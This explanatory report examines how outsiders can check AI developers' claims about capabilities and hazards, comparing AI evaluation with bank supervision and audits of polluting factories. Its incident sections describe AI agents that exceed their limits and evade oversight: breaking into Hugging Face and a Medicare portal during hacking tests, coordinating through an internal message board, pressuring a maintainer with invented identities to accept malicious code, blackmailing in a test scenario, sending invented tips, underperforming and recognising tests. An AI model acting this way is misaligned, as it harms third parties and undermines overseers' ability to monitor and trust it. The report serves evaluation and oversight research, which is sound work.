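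Passing the automatic checks may also prove less than it appears to. In a separate study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the software projects to review solutions that had passed, and they would not have accepted many of them. The reviewers covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but their judgement is closer to what an employer would want to know. Errors in the test environment can also inflate scores. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, apparently because of a misconfigured environment.

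Summary measures can hide where their data came from. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses scores from tests that Epoch runs itself, from outside leaderboards and from developers. Of the 353 scores that the SPAR project took from Epoch's database, developers had reported 177. Checking a developer's claims against such an index therefore partly means checking them against the developer's own scores.

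FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is an older example of a test with ties to a developer, as Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI. In late 2024, OpenAI announced a high score for an early version of its model o3, but Epoch measured a lower score when it tested the released version in 2025. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch's possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since one version of the test had 180 problems and another had 290. ARC Prize, which had tested the early version on its own puzzles, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power.

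These differences could explain the gap without any misreporting. Funding is a separate concern because a developer that pays for a test may see the problems in advance or influence what they cover, and an outsider who reruns the same problems would not notice either.

### Cyber capability and AI research

Independent evidence is much better for some capabilities than for others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of how well models can attack computer systems, so the public does not have to rely on developers' scores. CAISI does similar work in the United States, including on models from companies that publish no cyber results. For example, it tested GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had reported none. CAISI gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far it could get towards a working attack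 on each. It also set the model puzzles from a hacking competition platform.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome's code engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in this field as Claude Opus 4.6, released roughly four months earlier. It tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, because a refusal would otherwise have looked like an inability. Models may recognise tests or deliberately underperform on them, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that results also depend so much on the prompt and the examples that it is hard to prove a model cannot do something dangerous.

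Outside evaluators are well placed to test cyber capability because a computer can verify whether an attack worked, and they can write new tasks without the developer's help. Testing whether AI can automate AI research is much harder for them because the best records of that work are inside the companies, and only the companies can say how much time a model saved their staff. Anthropic has published figures showing that its model Claude succeeds increasingly often in open-ended programming sessions, but the figures rely on a language model to judge success. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

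Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw, the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resemble the data it can handle. Claude had six days, $3,000 to cover its own usage, further credit for experiments and internet access. It could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. For each question, researchers who had written the original paper then graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference.

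They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The model had done all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented computers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected it to get stuck on errors. But its research judgement was poor. It began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human authors, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests that could not have shown whether they would work. In the study of personas, it planned to explore for 42 hours but chose an approach after five. When an AI reviewer repeatedly told it that its drafts were not good enough, it added caveats instead of starting again. In both projects, it left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

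To test whether the harness had caused the earlier failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found more realistic data, but it used up its budget in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

The study meets some conditions for a good outside signal very well, because the questions were new and the graders were experts with no stake in the developers' success. Its weakest point is its sample of only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they published the reviews so that others can judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

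The results concern a different task, so they do not contradict the developers' claims. A model that can do the engineering but cannot choose a promising direction could still save a researcher weeks on a project the researcher has planned. To check the developers' figures, outsiders would have to judge a random sample of the sessions and projects on which those figures are based.

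## Checking what AI developers report about hazards

An outsider can test within days whether a model can break into computer networks. To check a developer's claim that the model is unlikely to cause serious harm, the outsider also needs to know who will use it, for what, and how well the safeguards will work. Some of that information doesn't exist yet, and most of it is held by the developer, which, like a bank, gains from a low risk rating.

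To see how much depends on circumstances, write the expected number of harmful events in a year as

N × a × f × h

where N is the number of tasks the model performs, a is the share of tasks in which the user or the model attempts something dangerous, f is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and h is the share of the remaining attempts that cause harm. The numbers below are invented and describe one model in two settings.

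| | Public product | Developer's internal hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, N | 100 million | 1 million |
| Dangerous attempts, a | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts that get past safeguards, f | 1% | 50% |
| Of those, attempts that cause harm, h | 10% | 10% |
| Expected harmful events | 1 | 50 |

The model has the same capabilities in both columns, so a capability test would not reveal that it causes 50 times as much harm in the setting with a hundredth of the tasks.

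For the worst harms, there are no outcomes to compare with a rating. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents, as older dangerous industries did. They also found that most developers' frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. Outsiders therefore cannot measure whether a hazard rating is right, but they can look for evidence against the claims it is based on.

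### Incidents that outsiders noticed

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the company did not know whose model was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents had searched other companies' systems for the answers.

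The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and the internet |
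| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
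| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what those signs meant. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents concerned OpenAI's own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

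OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, when it already knew what to look for. A bank does something somewhat similar when it shows that its new model would have predicted last year's defaults.

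A second incident took longer to become public. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. Anyone counting incidents from public statements in July or August would have missed it. The Hugging Face disclosure was fully independent evidence, because the victim detected the intrusion with its own equipment and published before OpenAI did. When outsiders learn of an incident only from the developer, they rely on the developer's own evidence, and the developer decides when to release it.

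Anthropic's incidents were mostly of this kind. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It overlooked some transcripts in that search, and in August it found a fourth case, from January. The same outside supplier provided all four tests, and its instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

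Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had too readily interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the record for Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early incident report can therefore misidentify the cause even when its facts are accurate.

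These cases show that a developer's test environments can fail to contain its models, and that the developer may not notice quickly. They also count against relying on pre-release tests, since Anthropic says its own pre-release tests gave no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended). Such behaviour may still be rare.

### Why incident counts are not rates

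To turn a count into a rate, a checker has to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six test runs, or one run in 23,500. A much wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents involving seven runs, or one run in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had little chance to attack anyone.

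A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the model could reach the internet and had some reason to misuse it. Anthropic later simulated such a situation, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Each of these figures describes a different set of circumstances, so none of them is the true rate of misbehaviour.

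Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. Suppose two developers each run a million tasks. The first has 10 incidents and notices 8, while the second has 40 and notices 4. The second developer's agents misbehave four times as often, yet it reports half as many incidents, so comparing the two counts would make the company with better monitoring look worse.

A simple count of incidents also ignores severity. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in October, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The message ended up as spam, but the case would count the same as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

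Banks avoid most of these problems because they know how many borrowers they had at the start of the year and largely share a definition of default. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. It had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. A common log would help with defining incidents and judging their severity, but outsiders would still need the number of runs and some estimate of how many incidents the monitoring misses.

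### Trials with people

Some hazard ratings depend on how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. A developer might argue that its model knows a lot of biology but wouldn't enable a beginner to make a dangerous virus, since laboratory work requires practical skill. Researchers can test this by giving some people the model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do in a laboratory.

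*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without language models on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

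In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. That is about four people and five people respectively, too few to provide much evidence about small or moderate effects. A standard calculation gives a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +6. As a ratio, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have prevented most of the successes that would otherwise have occurred, or nearly tripled them.

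Hong and colleagues' trial had about 77 people in each group, too few to settle the question. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, by the same standards as for bank ratings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection).

The separate tasks provide somewhat more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This result is also compatible with no benefit or with a substantial one.

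The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists, since about 95% of those who used them failed. It doesn't show that current models are safe. The trial tested beginners, whereas Anthropic's main concern about Mythos 5 was the help it could give to well-resourced attackers. The models tested were also already an older generation when Hong and colleagues published, about six months after the trial ended. Developers have released much stronger models since the trial, and no comparable laboratory trial of them seems to have appeared. A bank's default record also describes the past, but corporate borrowers change much more slowly than AI models.

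### Outside tests of behaviour

An evaluator can also put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained such a count by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

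In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm. Its monitoring was not much better than the developers', since three days passed before AISI noticed the problem through unusual network traffic on 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

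Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few cases, a suitable 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. This gives 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval covers only the effect of chance, and a breakdown by model shows how little the overall figure means.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
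|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs with such actions. The 8.2% is an average that depends on how often AISI happened to use each model, and no user encounters that mixture. At the rates in the table, about 26 of 122 runs would have included unauthorised actions if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had tested only Sol.

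Even the figure for one model is not a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the systems the agents were allowed to attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution. That probably encouraged misbehaviour, though AISI also saw misbehaviour in correctly configured runs.

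The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Since one run could make misbehaviour in another more likely, the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would lower AISI's 8.2% to about one in 1,200. Nobody has shown that the reduction applies to AISI's result, and the estimate comes from the developer whose safeguards are in question. Still, it suggests that a rate measured without safeguards could overstate the public product's rate by a factor of 100 or more.

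The definition of misbehaviour also matters. In another set of hacking tests, AISI counted any action that was outside the task's limits or explicitly prohibited. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These tests involved an earlier Mythos model, but they make OpenAI's model look worse than Anthropic's, so a developer could choose whichever comparison favours it.

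AISI's 122 runs refute the claim that current models would never deceive real people unless told to, because AISI had given no such instruction. The runs don't rule out that uninstructed deception is very rare in ordinary use, and AISI says it does not yet know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

All such results are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who thinks evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Volkswagen's cars polluted less when they detected a test. An AI model might also behave better in a test, but it might behave worse if it decides that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating,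 correctly, that the environment was simulated. The result could therefore overstate or understate the harm they would do to a real system.

Behavioural tests can still support some conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task they are doing. Anthropic also found no sign of such goals when it investigated its own incidents.

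### What a clean record would prove

Suppose a developer says that its model takes a certain harmful action in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator wants to confirm this. The 3/n rule for loan portfolios without defaults also applies here. If AISI had found nothing in its 122 runs, it could have ruled out only rates above about 2.5%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, an evaluator needs

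n = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

independent trials without a single failure. That is nearly 250 times as many runs as AISI conducted. If one trial did fail, the evaluator would need about 47,000 in total to establish the same limit.

Running a model 30,000 times on a short task is easy enough, but Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours in the runs that led to its incidents. At 10 hours each, 30,000 trials would take 300,000 hours. An evaluator can run many copies at once, so the main obstacle is cost rather than time.

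Making the trials independent is harder. An evaluator who repeats one task 30,000 times learns a lot about that task but almost nothing about others. Even if the tasks vary, a shared weakness in their design would make the results correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01 between trials, the earlier formula for correlated cases reduces 30,000 trials to the equivalent of about 100, and a clean record would rule out only rates above roughly 3%.

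In a fictional scenario Anthropic used to test for blackmail, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame reports that several later models never did so in the original test. If each had 100 runs, each model's true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 3%. Anthropic cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result.

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 may not be reassuring. A product that performs 10 million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. Most of those failures might be trivial, and safeguards might stop others. But for a harm that must never happen, a developer would have to claim a far lower rate, which no feasible number of trials could confirm. The developer has to rely on an argument instead, for example that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm, or that the harm could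 happen only if several safeguards failed together.

### Reviews of the developer's argument

The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Anthropic made Claude.

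Outside reviewers examine whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. METR (2026) found that the February edition gave inadequate evidence for its argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

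METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. A flaw in the argument for a rating does not show that the rating is wrong.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk that Opus 4.6 would secretly undermine the work it was given. In March, METR agreed that this risk was very low, though not negligible. But it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for several weeks without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. This happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't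 contradict what METR said, but it shows how much an absence of known incidents depends on someone having looked for them.

The misalignment section of the August report got a lighter review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. They could find faults in its reasoning, but they would probably have missed a false statement about Anthropic's monitoring or test results. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

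METR had far more access for the section on automated research, examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

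METR did its own analysis, but used Anthropic's data. The 1.9 figure is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and includes models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Any error in Anthropic's scores would carry over into METR's estimate. With this much access, though, METR had a better chance of noticing an error than someone reading a published report.

Readers cannot repeat METR's analysis because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up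 too. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public trusting METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

### Which of Anthropic's ratings have outside support

Two of the judgements in the August report have some outside confirmation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was low but questioned Anthropic's methods. METR's review used only Anthropic's account, so it supports Anthropic's reasoning more than its factual claims.

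The rating for automated research has stronger but incomplete support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its policy describes as "dramatic acceleration". The outside evidence supports Anthropic's estimate of the danger better than its statement of which threshold it has reached.

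Neither review covers chemical and biological weapons, and no published outside review seems to confirm Anthropic's rating for them. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the whole report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't confirm the rating either, because it studied beginners using older models.

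METR's agreement about automated research also applies only to the models that existed on 15 July. Anthropic has since finished training at least two more, which The Indian Express calls Model 3 and Model 4. McCandlish said in November that the company would, within weeks, publish its own account of where it stands in relation to its policy.

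## Who checks AI developers, with what access and whose money

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, but a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's permission. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) has the legal power to demand a bank's records, question its staff and enter its offices, and the bank cannot end an inspection because it dislikes the findings. An outside evaluator examining an AI developer's internal evidence usually works under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

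| | Bank supervisor in the euro area | AI evaluator in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal records | By law | By the developer's permission |
| Choice of what to examine | The supervisor's | Usually negotiated with the developer |
| Data | Same forms and definitions for all banks | Different tests, settings and reports |
| Time | Continuous, with inspections that can take months | Often days or weeks before a release, sometimes none |
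| Money | Compulsory fees from banks | Often a contract with the developer, or free use of its models |
| Power after a bad finding | Can restrict a model or withdraw permission to use it | Can publish, if its contract allows |

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do not need developers' money, but they too rely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Researchers could compare default rates at 45 banks because all of those banks fill in the same supervisory form, but AI evaluators have no common form. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), attributes the variation in what evaluators disclose to their different roles and interests, and proposes general principles for reporting. Such principles would help readers understand each report but would not be enough to let them compare developers.

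A check can be reliable even if the firm being checked pays for it. Banks pay the ECB a yearly fee for supervision, but a regulation sets the fee and a bank cannot switch to a more lenient supervisor, whereas an AI developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

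A developer can also influence an evaluator without paying it, because an evaluator can't do the work without access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The cost of using the models adds to this dependence. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text developers charge for, and OpenAI paid for the credits (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). A non-profit could hardly spend that much on every investigation.

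### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a firm can no longer choose and pay its own checker. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors can lose their certification for a false report, and may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

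*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator at 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to a reformed scheme and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random |
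| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Second measurement that could affect the auditor | None | A random 20% of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from independent engineering colleges took the second measurements. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

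To find out how accurate the usual audits were, the colleges also measured pollution at some factories outside the reformed scheme, without telling the auditors. The auditors' readings there were too low on average, and many were just below the legal limit. An auditor hiding a violation has reason to report a reading just below the limit, since a very clean result might look suspicious. Under the reformed scheme, the average understatement was 50% to 70% smaller.

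In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. They reported more truthfully when the factory was not their customer, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

Some of the false reports may have come from honest readings. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, which might have made the auditor's reading lower than an unannounced one. Duflo and colleagues expected factories in the reformed scheme to do this more, if anything, because they could no longer count on a lenient auditor. That would make the reform look less effective than it was.

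Factories in the reformed scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest factories. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe an assigned auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee does not cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor will be tempted to skip it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries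 or countries.

### What an AI scheme could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge each large developer a compulsory fee and pay evaluators a fixed rate that covers staff and computing. The fee should also cover the cost of evaluators' access to the developer's models, since free credits from the developer would bring back the dependence that central payment is meant to remove.

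Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous skills in biology or hacking. A public body could vet those with the right expertise in advance and then choose among them at random, so that developers would not have to share confidential information with unvetted organisations. But if a field had only two or three candidates, a developer would still know roughly which organisations to try to win over.

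Repeating the measurements should work better for AI capability tests than for factory chimneys. A factory's pollution can change in ten days, but a developer can keep a copy of the model and test harness exactly as the first evaluator used them. A second evaluator could then rerun a random sample of the tests.

How much to repeat depends on how many reports each evaluator makes. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had only an 11% chance of escaping a second measurement of all of them (0.8^10), if the regulator chose readings independently. An AI evaluator might do only two large reviews a year. If a public body repeated 20% of whole reviews, both would escape in 64% of years. It would be better to repeat part of every review. Suppose a review contains 50 claims, five of them false, and a second evaluator checks ten at random. The chance that at least one false claim is among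 them is

1 − C(45, 10) / C(50, 10) = 69%

Evaluators should be paid for accuracy only on facts that someone can measure again, such as a test score or the number of failed safeguards. Nobody can measure a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low" again. If a public body paid evaluators to agree with each other on such judgements, the evaluators would have a reason to guess each other's opinions, just as banks may copy the median probability of default.

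An AI scheme would also need a regulator that acts on the reports. Gujarat's regulator had already often penalised factories when it had evidence against them. Without the prospect of penalties, better evidence gives a developer less reason to change its behaviour.

### How much access, and at what cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first matches current best practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for developers of leading models. At the second, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They recommend that the companies with the most advanced models aim for this level soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

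At the higher levels, auditors would need to know how the company trained the model and how it divides its computing power, see records of its decisions, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors' conclusions should lapse when the facts they depend on change, because a new model or harness can make them misleading within days.

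The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that everyone use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors, like the one created under a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems or might be hired to do so. They know the work well but would benefit from more demand for it.

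AI developers have ties to policy research too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, lists 13 authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom CalMatters identifies as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Readers should know about this tie, though it doesn't show that the report favours Anthropic.

The best argument for deep access is that some dangers may not show in the finished model. Suppose a model deceives its testers halfway through training, and the developer trains it until the deception stops. The finished model may have become honest or learned to hide the behaviour, and it would pass the same tests either way. Earlier versions of the model and the record of what the training rewarded could help an evaluator tell which had happened.

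Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (secretly working towards goals the developer did not intend), wants outsiders to examine this kind of evidence. It argues that testing the finished model will not be enough, and that evaluators should also be able to study intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If outsiders do not do the assessment themselves, Apollo thinks they should at least verify the developer's safety claims. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

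The cost of deep access is that the evaluator's evidence comes from the developer. Suppose an outsider running its own tests estimates how often a model misbehaves, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. An evaluator inside the company has more data and would err by only 1 point if the data were sound, but the developer's records are biased by b points. The insider's typical error is then

√(1² + b²)

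The insider is more accurate when b is below √8, or about 2.8 points. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why deep access is usually worth having even when the developer's records are imperfect. The danger, again, is that the insider will repeat the developer's error, because the insider's figure contains the developer's bias.

Evaluators can limit this problem by drawing their own random samples and repeating some measurements from outside the company. A legal right of access would also help. The developer's data could still be wrong, but evaluators could ask awkward questions without risking their access to it or their next project.

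### The law in December 2026

The rules differ most in whether anyone outside the developer must look at all, and in what happens if the outsider finds a problem.

| | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the developer must disclose | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No compulsory outside check | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |
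| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing new | No automatic consequence for the developer |
| California, November proposals | Licensed verifiers, whom the state might assign; companies would pay fees | Access for verifiers, faster incident reports | Emergency shutdown order |
| New York, RAISE Act | No compulsory outside check | Safety framework, serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
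| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer under the code; the European Commission can also appoint experts | Safety reports to the Commission, serious incidents | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | The developer, voluntarily | No legal duty | No legal penalty |

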